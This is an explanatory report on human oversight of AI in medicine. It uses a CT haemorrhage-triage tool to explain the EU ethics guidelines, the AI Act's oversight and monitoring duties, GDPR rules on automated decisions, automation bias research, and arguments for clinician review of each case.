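# Human oversight of AI decisions in medicine: what the EU requires, how regular checks work, and the risk of uncritical acceptance

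## What it means for people to oversee an AI's recommendations

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can intervene to reduce harm from its use. In medicine, such systems read scans, estimate risks or suggest treatments, usually for a clinician who then acts. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* is a 2020 checklist by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of independent advisers to the European Commission. The first of its seven requirements is "human agency and oversight". The EU's AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, including many medical ones. It is harder to define what the overseers should do.

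Suppose a hospital uses software to look for bleeding on CT (computed tomography) scans of the head, which are cross-sectional images made with X-rays. The software estimates the probability of bleeding as each scan comes in and flags scans above a threshold. A radiologist reads the flags, looks at the images and writes the report that the emergency team acts on. A senior radiologist periodically reviews a batch of finished cases for mistakes by the software or the first radiologist. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show who does what. It adds a clinical safety officer who watches for drift, a change over time in the data, the setting or the disease that alters how well the software performs. The risks it lists are missed findings, late diagnoses and unnecessary interventions.

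A flag is a recommendation that somebody look at a scan soon because it probably shows blood. A decision is the step that changes the patient's care, such as the signed report or the call to operate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) made this distinction when it cleared a haemorrhage tool named Scaida BrainCT-ICH. Under the terms of the clearance, the product is not a diagnostic device, radiologists who receive a notification must still view the full images, and scans without a flag get the ordinary reading.

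In a working hospital, recommending and deciding are harder to separate. Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, a similar product that FDA (2023) cleared, moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's worklist. It never lowers a scan's priority, but every scan that moves up makes some other scan wait longer, and no person approves the change. So the software recommends a diagnosis and also, in a small way, decides which patients wait.

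Each flag involves two organisations, which the AI Act calls the provider and the deployer. The provider is the company or body that develops the AI system and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, which here means the hospital. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces the Act's definitions of both terms. The two are linked by the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider designed it for, as stated in its instructions and documentation. Scaida BrainCT-ICH is intended only to help radiologists decide which scans to read first, and only for head CT scans without contrast dye in patients aged 22 or over. A hospital that ran it on a fourteen-year-old would be using it outside its intended purpose, even if the flag turned out to be right.

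### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The High-Level Expert Group on AI distinguishes three arrangements, and a hospital can have all of them at once.

Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The radiologist is in the loop, since each flag passes under their eyes before anyone treats the patient, and they can reject it. (They are not in the loop for the reordering of the queue, which has already happened by the time they sit down.)

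Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation, without handling each decision. For example, a senior radiologist might audit last month's cases, or a safety officer might track how many scans the tool flags each week. Their work comes too late to help the patient being treated now, but they can notice that the tool misses a certain kind of bleed and get the provider to retrain it. Gaube and colleagues call a radiologist's correction of a single output real-time oversight, and this slower work on accumulated results systemic oversight. They also describe a compliance layer, where a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order retraining.

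Human-in-command means people oversee the system's overall activity and decide whether, when and how to use it. The head of radiology is in command when she allows the tool only on adult emergency scans, or switches it off after a month of poor results.

All of these definitions concern what people are able to do, but people may lack that ability in practice. A radiologist who has no time to open the images, for example, is still formally in the loop. Gaube and colleagues therefore attach two conditions to intervention. The overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act, and must have enough control for the action to have an effect. They warn that oversight can create an illusion of human control when people carry the responsibility without that power.

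### Automation bias

Even an overseer with time, knowledge and authority may accept an AI's recommendation uncritically. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, produces two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive or warning without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

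In the CT example, a radiologist makes an error of commission by reporting a bleed because the tool flagged a bright spot that was really a harmless calcium deposit. An error of omission happens when the tool doesn't flag a thin film of blood and the radiologist, partly reassured, scrolls past it. Omission may be more worrying in this setting. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A triage tool gives no such advice, but a tired reader could take the absence of a flag to mean that the scan is normal.

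The idea of automation bias came out of aviation, where researchers wanted to know how crews were affected when computers took over much of the routine work of flying. Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flight task, half of them with a monitoring aid that they knew to be fallible. On six events that the aid failed to announce, the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the unaided ones 0.18. On six others the aid gave wrong advice, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. The aided group still did better over the whole session. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reported that complacency, the slackening of attention that goes with automation, affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. In medicine, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues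 (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both kinds of error with software that issues drug alerts, and *Black Box Warning* adds cases of clinicians who accepted wrong computer readings of heart tracings. The current worry is about systems that write prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

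Alberdi et al. (2009) object that words such as "over-reliance" suggest a mistaken explanation of why people err with computer support, and so lead to the wrong remedies. Managers who diagnose over-reliance tend to order training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. This is a fair reason to use "automation bias" as the name for a pattern of errors, without assuming what the reader was thinking.

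### Counting the errors

To tell whether a tool is wrong, people need a better answer to compare its output with. The best available answer, such as an expert panel's verdict or a confirmed diagnosis, is called the reference standard. Two figures measure the tool's accuracy against this standard. Sensitivity is the share of scans with bleeding that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of scans without bleeding that it does not flag.

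The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 head scans, 100 of which show bleeding. That proportion is realistic, because *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) reports bleeding in 10.5% of 2,960 head scans.

| | Bleeding (reference standard) | No bleeding (reference standard) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 90 | 90 | 180 |
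| Tool does not flag it | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and specificity is 810 out of 900, also 90%. Even at these rates, half of the flags are false. Scans without bleeding are nine times as common as scans with it, so a 10% error rate among them produces as many flags as the real bleeds do. Each of the 90 false flags could lead to a commission error, and each of the 10 missed bleeds, scattered among 820 unflagged scans, could lead to an omission error.

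A false flag takes up a radiologist's time even when the radiologist recognizes the mistake. One study in the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that the median reading time rose by 1 minute 14 seconds when the tool had wrongly flagged a scan.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common bleeding is among the patients scanned. In the test that supported Scaida BrainCT-ICH, about 64% of the 294 scans showed bleeding. If 640 of the invented tool's 1,000 scans showed bleeding, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, it would raise 612 flags, of which 576 (94%) would be right. The rate of bleeding also varies within a single emergency department. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* reports bleeding in 38.4% of patients with major trauma and 9.6% of those with minor trauma. A radiologist who learned to trust the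 flags on badly injured patients would trust them too much on the rest.

Raising the threshold at which a tool flags a scan increases its specificity but lowers its sensitivity. On thin-slice scans, the Annalise tool at its lowest tested threshold caught 91.4% of acute subdural and epidural bleeds (blood between the brain and the skull), with a specificity of 86.7%. At the highest tested threshold, specificity rose to 96.9% and sensitivity fell to 86.5%, according to the FDA summary. People have to choose the threshold, because the software cannot judge whether missed bleeds or false alarms do more harm.

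Published accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. Scaida BrainCT-ICH reached a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 88.7% against the readings of three neuroradiologists, with the most experienced breaking ties. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites studies under real clinical conditions with sensitivities from 92% to 98.1% and specificities from 89.7% to 96%. These figures don't establish that Scaida is the weaker product. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage* lists varying reference standards among the reasons why studies of these tools are hard to compare. Tombach and colleagues, for example, used the original radiology report combined with one further radiologist's reading. A hospital can also overestimate a tool's accuracy if its reference standard is the report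 of a radiologist who had already seen the tool's flag, because automation bias can affect that report.

### Four ways to depart from what the designers intended

A provider tests a tool once, on certain scans, for a certain purpose. After that, the tool's recommendations can differ in four ways from those its designers intended.

A software update can change which scans get flagged, and a hospital that trusted the old version has no direct experience of the new one. In June 2026, for example, the FDA cleared Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, which outlines and measures bright areas on head scans, along with a plan that lets the company make agreed changes without a new application (FDA, 2026).

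Drift usually means that the patients or the equipment change while the software stays the same. For example, the Annalise tool's sensitivity for subdural and epidural bleeds was 91.4% on thin CT slices and 82.4% on thicker ones at the same threshold, so a hospital that switched from thin to thicker slices would have reason to worry.

People may use an AI tool for something it isn't intended to do. In a 2022 letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA warned that health care providers might not know that tools that flag blocked arteries in the brain are meant only to prioritise scans. It said that relying on them for diagnosis could lead to missed diagnoses, injury or death.

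A tool's designers may also have built it to predict something that doesn't match its purpose. For example, radiologists labelled the Annalise training scans for the presence of four kinds of bleeding, but the purpose of reordering a queue is to reach the most urgent patient first. A small bleed that needs only observation can get the same flag as one that is compressing the brain.

The last two are hard to detect from accuracy figures alone. A tool's sensitivity and specificity can stay the same while doctors use it for something other than its intended purpose, or while that purpose doesn't match what patients need. Somebody has to compare the figures with the intended purpose, and the intended purpose with patients' needs.

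People disagree about where the human effort should go. Some favour case-by-case review, in which a clinician judges each output before it takes effect, because the person with the patient and the images at hand is best placed to catch an error. Others favour periodic checks, in which people examine a sample of outputs or a set of performance figures on a schedule, because a system's failures can be hard to see in individual cases. Sceptics of mandated oversight argue that a legal duty to monitor the AI gives false assurance, since the people responsible often cannot do what the law expects of them. Some would drop case-by-case review wherever the clinician does not improve on what the AI achieves alone.

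## What the EU guidelines and the AI Act require

The EU's texts on human oversight call for some review of individual outputs and some periodic checks of the system, but they differ in legal force. The guidelines are voluntary, the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices start to apply in 2028, and data protection law already applies.

### The 2019 guidelines and the 2020 checklist

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the European Commission, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group's 52 members revised a first draft after more than 500 commenters responded. The members started from four ethical principles, including respect for human autonomy, and derived the guidelines' seven requirements from them. The first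 requirement is "human agency and oversight", which some translations render as "human primacy and supervision".

In this requirement, agency means that an AI system should help people make better and more informed choices. Oversight means that people can override the system, decline to use it in a particular situation and monitor what it does. *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a summary by the think tank cep, adds that public enforcers must be able to oversee how organisations use AI.

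Under the guidelines, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing it needs and the stricter its governance must be. In the CT example, a radiologist looks at every flagged scan, but nobody approves the reordering of the queue. By this rule, the reordering needs more testing than the flag, even though the flag looks like the more serious output. The rule would also allow a hospital to replace case-by-case review with more testing, but the group did not say how much testing would be enough.

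In July 2020 the group turned the seven requirements into its self-assessment checklist. More than 350 stakeholders had taken part in a pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Several of the questions on human agency and oversight apply directly to the CT tool. Could users come to over-rely on the system, and does the organisation have procedures to prevent that? Have the overseers been trained specifically in oversight? Is there a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation? Can the organisation detect and respond to harmful effects on users or patients?

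A further question is what special oversight self-learning or autonomous systems get. This matters because if the radiology department's bleeding-detection tool kept adjusting itself to the scans it had read, last month's audit would describe an earlier version of the tool.

The questions closest to a periodic check are on a different page of the checklist, under technical robustness and safety. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether the organisation continuously measures risks and whether it has a way to decide when a change to the system merits a new safety review. A hospital that completed only the oversight page would miss the question about software updates.

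Neither document is binding. Smuha describes the guidelines as voluntary and reports that the group wanted practical tools partly so that signing up to them would not become an empty public relations exercise. The checklist includes a disclaimer that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. It also sets no pass mark, so a hospital could truthfully answer that it trains its overseers even if it has only shown them one short video.

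### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law, and its Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems only. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, such as credit scoring, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under a law listed in Annex I. Medical devices fall under the second route. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a law firm's briefing, notes that only a narrow category of devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, can avoid high-risk classification. The CT tool would not qualify, because the device rules require an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis.

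Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Much of the later legal argument depends on the word "effectively". The company that makes the CT tool must meet this requirement at the design stage, before any radiologist sees a flag.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when a system is used for its intended purpose and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a provider could foresee a radiologist using a triage tool for diagnosis, since the FDA has already warned about this with software for blocked arteries. The paragraph emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so a provider cannot use oversight to excuse a poor tool.

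Paragraph 3 of Article 14 requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some measures into the system, such as a display that marks the region of the scan that triggered the flag. It identifies others for the hospital to carry out, such as a second reading of unflagged scans on night shifts. The provider chooses both kinds of measure, and Article 14 gives the hospital no role in that choice, even though the hospital knows its own night shifts far better.

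Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

**(a) Understand and monitor.** Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor its operation so that they notice anomalies and unexpected performance. A single radiologist can learn a tool's limits, such as that it catches fewer bleeds on thick CT slices, but monitoring is much harder for one person. Suppose the sensitivity of the invented tool fell from 90% to 80%. In 1,000 scans with 100 bleeds, it would miss 20 bleeds instead of 10, or one extra miss per 100 scans. A radiologist who reads 30 head scans in a shift would meet an extra miss about once every three shifts, and would know of it only after finding the bleed without the tool's help. Somebody has to combine the results of many cases to detect a fall like that.

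**Point (b) is about remaining aware of automation bias.** The Act specifically mentions systems that, like the CT tool, supply information or recommendations for human decisions. This clause has drawn the most legal commentary and is discussed separately below.

**(c) Interpret the output correctly.** For the CT tool, this mostly means knowing how likely a flag is to be correct. In the invented example, half of all flags are false. A radiologist who reads a flag as "90% likely to be a bleed" has confused sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct.

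**(d) Decline, disregard, override or reverse.** A radiologist can easily dismiss a false flag, but moving the scan back down the queue does not recover the time another patient has already waited. When the system misses a bleed, the radiologist has no output to override, so this power helps against errors of commission but does very little against errors of omission.

**(e) Intervene or stop.** People must be able to interrupt the system, through a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. A hospital has to work out what a safe state is. If the tool stops and the worklist returns to its ordinary order, patients are no worse off than before the hospital bought it, as long as all the staff know it has stopped. If they believe it is still running, they will assume that it has checked every scan and found nothing to flag.

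These four paragraphs require the provider to make it possible for people to oversee the system, but they don't require anyone to look at each output. A tool could therefore satisfy Article 14 when it is sold and then go unwatched for a year.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act has no similar requirement for a person to check every brain scan. A radiologist who reads every image does so because of the product's instructions, professional duty and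 hospital policy. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, marks no part of the article as changed by that summer's amendment.

### Which duties call for continuing checks

The continuing work comes from other articles, chiefly Article 26 for the hospital and Article 72 for the provider.

Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to ignore a flag does not really have that authority. Support presumably includes time, though the Act does not define the word. The hospital must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and pass relevant findings to the provider. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and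 inform the provider and the authorities.

This is a real duty to keep checking, but it is only as demanding as the provider's instructions. An instruction to "compare flags with final diagnoses every month, and call us if sensitivity falls below 85%" would require regular, specific work, whereas "monitor performance regularly" would require hardly any.

The deployer must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, as far as it controls them, for at least six months. A hospital that audits its CT tool once a year but deletes logs after six months would have lost half the year's record before the audit. The logs can show which scans the tool flagged and when, but to count the missed bleeds, someone has to link them to a reference standard, such as later diagnoses.

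Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness. Providers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions, and the system must perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. If a system continues to learn after release, its designers must eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for later operation. Suppose a CT tool learned from signed radiology reports, and the radiologists had seen its flags before signing. If the tool missed a thin bleed and the radiologist then overlooked it, the scan would enter the training data as normal, and the tool would learn to miss the next one with more confidence. Human review would make this worse, because the radiologist's signature would make the tool's mistake look like a fact. It is less clear how the rule applies to a provider that collects such reports and ships a retrained version once a year, although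 the mechanism would be the same.

Article 72, on post-market monitoring, contains the clearest requirement for continuing checks. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include Article 14, on human oversight, so in principle a provider should check whether people can still oversee its tool effectively, as well as whether the tool still finds blood. The provider depends on hospitals for much of the data, and they have their own reasons to be slow in sending it.

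Medical device law already works in a similar way. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to run a post-market surveillance system, and those with devices in the middle and upper risk classes must also write periodic safety reports. They must update the report at least every two years for class IIa, the lowest class that the CT tool could fall into, and at least every year for higher classes. The AI Act does not specify how many scans a hospital should re-read, how often, or what fall in sensitivity should cause concern. The Spanish supervisory agency tries to fill this gap with its practical guide.

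Article 14 requires that oversight be possible. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign people to oversee the system and to keep monitoring it, and Article 72 requires the provider to keep measuring its performance. Articles 26 and 72 contain much of what supporters of periodic checks want. The texts offer less support for case-by-case review, since Article 14 allows a radiologist to reject a flag but doesn't require the radiologist to consider it.

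### What a duty to enable awareness can achieve

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that Article 14 of the AI Act names. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) can tell in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, no earlier provision of EU law names a cognitive bias at all. The wording was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament had referred to experiments in which people came to trust AI more than their own judgement, but Laux and Ruschemeier find nothing in the legislative history that explains why automation bias was included and other biases were not.

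Their central objection is that the clause places the duty on the provider, who controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Psychologists trace the bias to tiredness, conscientiousness, accountability for the outcome, training, the way the screen presents information, workload, the complexity of the task and the social setting. The provider of a CT tool controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital controls the workload, the training and the rota, including whether one radiologist covers three emergency departments at four in the morning.

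Laux and Ruschemeier try to close the gap by interpreting the word "necessary" in Article 26, which requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary training and support. They read it in the light of Article 14 and argue that if the legislators thought automation bias important enough to name there, deployers should also have to address it, as far as they control its causes. They claim only that this reading is possible and plausible, and a hospital's lawyers could fairly reply that Article 26 does not mention the bias.

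To enable awareness, a provider could add a line to the manual, or a box on the start screen, warning that users tend to over-rely on automated output. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do no more than this. They think that would break the law, because paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour is not effective. They read the article as requiring providers to find out whether their measures work. That seems the better reading of the article as a whole, but the clause itself requires only awareness, and people can be aware of a bias and still be affected by it, as the students in Skitka's flight experiment were.

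The clause is also too narrow because useful remedies, such as a lighter workload, may reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it. A provider anxious to comply could also push users towards distrust. In the invented example, a radiologist suspicious enough to dismiss one in ten of the 90 correct flags would miss nine bleeds that the tool had found, nearly as many as the ten the tool missed. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may leave out this opposite error because legislators would rather tolerate human mistakes than let machines gain decision-making power. That preference is defensible for hiring decisions, where applicants may have an interest in a person deciding, but it is harder to defend to a patient whose bleed went untreated because the doctor had learned to doubt a correct flag.

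Enforcement is also difficult. An authority would need proof of a breach, since the provider could face a substantial fine, and awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier consider whether the occurrence of automation bias could serve as evidence that the duty has failed. A single wrong decision will rarely show automation bias, because a radiologist who confirms a false flag may have been careless or misread a difficult image. Researchers establish the bias over many decisions, usually in experiments, and re-enacting a hospital's work for a court case would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what warnings the overseers received and check time stamps for signs of inattention, such as a run of flagged scans with reports signed after ten seconds. This is another reason for a hospital to keep its logs longer than six months.

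They also find bias hard to prove because one must know the right answer before calling a decision biased. They borrow a hiring example in which an AI system selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones, a ratio of 75%. The provider has set a minimum ratio of 80%, yet the employer might still judge the process fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's number. This objection is weaker in diagnosis than in hiring. With the CT tool, a patient either had blood in the skull or did not, and a later scan or a panel of neuroradiologists can often settle the question. The objection still applies to decisions such as whether a small bleed was urgent.

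Laux and Ruschemeier would keep the clause. They propose that the technical standards written under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including the tendency to reject algorithmic advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also want the standards to hold deployers responsible along with providers. They think the best method might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias before relying on it, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies are keen to pay for this. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists.

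### When a person's part is too slight to count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people, including patients, a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. These exceptions are narrower for health data.

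The word "solely" is hard to apply when a person signs off what a computer proposed. The Court of Justice of the EU considered this problem in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely somebody was to repay, and banks used it when they considered a loan. The banks made the final decision, but a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision when the lender drew strongly on it. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the responsible person had full power to decide otherwise.

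A hospital could buy a tool that satisfies Article 14 of the AI Act, appoint trained radiologists under Article 26, remind them about automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if in practice the radiologists just followed the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier argue this, disagreeing with a more hopeful 2021 opinion from the EU's data protection authorities, which held that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right not to be subject to such decisions.

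It is unclear how far the SCHUFA reasoning applies to medicine. A radiologist who opens the images and forms a view has done more than a bank clerk who reads a score. A court might look at how often the radiologist agrees with the tool, as the invented figures illustrate. If 90 of 180 flagged scans show no blood, a radiologist who reported bleeding on 178 of them would be drawing on the tool in a way the Court would recognise, while one who reported it on 92 would not. But in a trauma unit where 576 of 612 flags are right, the agreement rate would not distinguish a careful reader from a passive one, because both would agree with nearly every flag. Somebody would have to check what the radiologist did with the 36 false ones.

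The reordering of the queue is more likely to fall under the rule, because no person takes part in it. Whether a longer wait for a scan reading affects a patient "similarly significantly" probably depends on how long the wait is and what the scan shows.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July. The Commission had wanted to tie the delay to the readiness of supporting measures, but the legislators chose fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

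Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* says the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, whose uses are listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency is listed in Annex III, so the earlier date applies, while the CT tool has the later date because it is a medical device. Until August 2028, a hospital with no organised oversight of its CT tool does not breach Article 26, though it may well fall short of its duties under data protection law or to its patients.

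Providers also had no finished standard showing them how to comply with the human oversight requirement in October 2026, when prEN 18229-1 was still a draft. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

Negotiators in 2026 disagreed on several points, including whether these rules should cover medical devices at all. The Act divides the product laws in Annex I into two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, which includes medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Commission must instead take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under the law for that product. The Parliament proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B.

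MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* supported the move. It argued that makers of software that helps pathologists detect cancer, for example, must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, so a separate procedure for the AI part would add no meaningful check. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) replied that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give it meaning. The industry's argument is reasonable on monitoring, since the device rules on post-market surveillance overlap heavily with Article 72. It is much weaker on oversight. The device rules require manufacturers to reduce errors of use, but they have no equivalent of Article 14 and do not require hospitals to appoint competent people with the authority to overrule the software.

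The deal of 7 May 2026 kept medical devices in Section A, and the final regulation added a power to limit duties that duplicate those in product law. The industry still considered the question open, and MedTech Europe announced in *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026) that it would shift its focus to the revision of the device rules.

That revision could reverse the outcome. The Commission proposed it on 16 December 2025. Its full title, reproduced in the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, shows that it would also amend the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. By June 2026, several national governments supported limiting the Act's application to devices, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Some of them wanted stronger powers to write AI requirements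 into the device rules.

RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that in early December 2026 the committee adopted a position on the proposal that largely keeps the Commission's text. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The national governments agreed their own position on 8 December, and in *Medizinprodukte*, a press release of that day, TÜV-Verband objected to lower safety requirements for AI in that text too. The association's members include companies that earn money by assessing devices, so it has an interest in the outcome, as the manufacturers do. The full Parliament had planned to vote in early 2027, and it must then agree a final text with the governments. If devices move to Section B before August 2028, Article 14 will never apply directly to the CT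 tool, and radiologists' legal power to understand, override and stop it will depend on what the Commission writes into the device rules.

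## The case for having a clinician judge every recommendation

Many doctors and medical ethicists think a clinician should have to judge each recommendation, which is more than Article 14 requires. The best-known version of this view is in the World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on AI for health, which the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2022), reissued. Under the guidance's first principle, "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions", and clinicians must be able to override an AI system. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) quotes WHO's principle more briefly as "the final decision should remain with humans".

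Professional bodies use similar language. Associations representing 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists told WHO's executive board that licensed professionals must "retain final clinical authority" (WHPA, *EB158 Individual Statement*, 2025). The American Medical Association adopted policies on physician oversight in June 2026, and its chief executive said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" (Physicians Practice, 2026).

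A clinician can hold final authority and still rarely step in, so not all of these bodies are asking for case-by-case review. WHO allows the amount of oversight to depend on the risk. The World Medical Association's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, "but always under human accountability". The Lithuanian bioethicists Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues are stricter. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), they want a risk score or proposed treatment to enter the decision "as evidence, not as a verdict". In radiology, they think neither an AI flag nor its absence should determine the diagnosis, and the radiologist should interpret the image in light of the patient's history.

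### What clinicians and patients want

Most clinicians interviewed or surveyed by researchers want to keep making decisions themselves. All participants interviewed for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* agreed that AI should not replace physicians as clinical decision-makers. Respondents to the survey *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* wrote that the doctors who advise rescue crews remotely should make all final decisions.

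For *Many roads lead to Rome* (2022), Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital about hypothetical decision-support software. Many were willing to delegate a lot of their work, as long as the physician kept final responsibility. Some wanted this because they thought a physician should always know what is going on. Others didn't want a computer telling them what to do, which is understandable but gives patients no reason to want the physician to have the final say.

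Clinicians' trust in AI also depends on how sick the patient is. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, at a health system in Atlanta. Of these, 75% would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but only 44% would for critically ill ones. 79% agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk. A bleed in the brain is an emergency, so the CT tool is used on the kind of patient for whom these clinicians trust AI least.

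Doctors' support is not unanimous. Of the 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia surveyed in *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 63.7% believed that AI will always require human oversight. Doctors also have a professional interest in keeping their authority, and their opinions can't show whether patients do better when a doctor reviews each output.

Patients don't share that interest, but those in the focus groups for *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* held much the same view. If they might have a serious neurological disease, all but three participants would choose a radiology practice that used AI, as long as radiologists remained responsible for the final diagnosis. One participant preferred fully automated AI in every case.

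### Four arguments for judging each case

**Clinicians have information about the patient that the system lacks.** The CT tool receives an image, but no information that the patient had brain surgery last week, which would make some blood normal, or that the same bright spot appeared on a scan three years ago. Omeljančiuk and colleagues borrow three questions from the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They accept that AI helps with the first two. The third also depends on the patient's values, such as whether a frail 90-year-old would want an operation.

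The factual part of this argument gets weaker as hospitals connect AI systems to patient records. One of the Ghent physicians thought a system with all the necessary information would often be more reliable than a human. The part about values holds up better, but it supports review by the doctor at the bedside more than review by the radiologist, who may never have met the patient and may know only the two lines on the request form.

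**Someone has to answer for the decision.** Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that the law cannot hold an AI system liable. They justify liability as a way to compensate victims and deter carelessness, and so far only people can pay compensation or fear the consequences of their actions. If a clinician reviews and confirms each diagnosis, an injured patient knows whom to hold responsible.

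But the hospital or the provider could also answer for a decision that no clinician reviewed. WHO even suggests holding everyone who develops or deploys the system collectively responsible, whatever control each of them had. The need for accountability therefore supports having a responsible party, but it doesn't show that this party must look at every scan. Omeljančiuk and colleagues add that nobody can sensibly hold clinicians accountable for a recommendation they had no power to decline.

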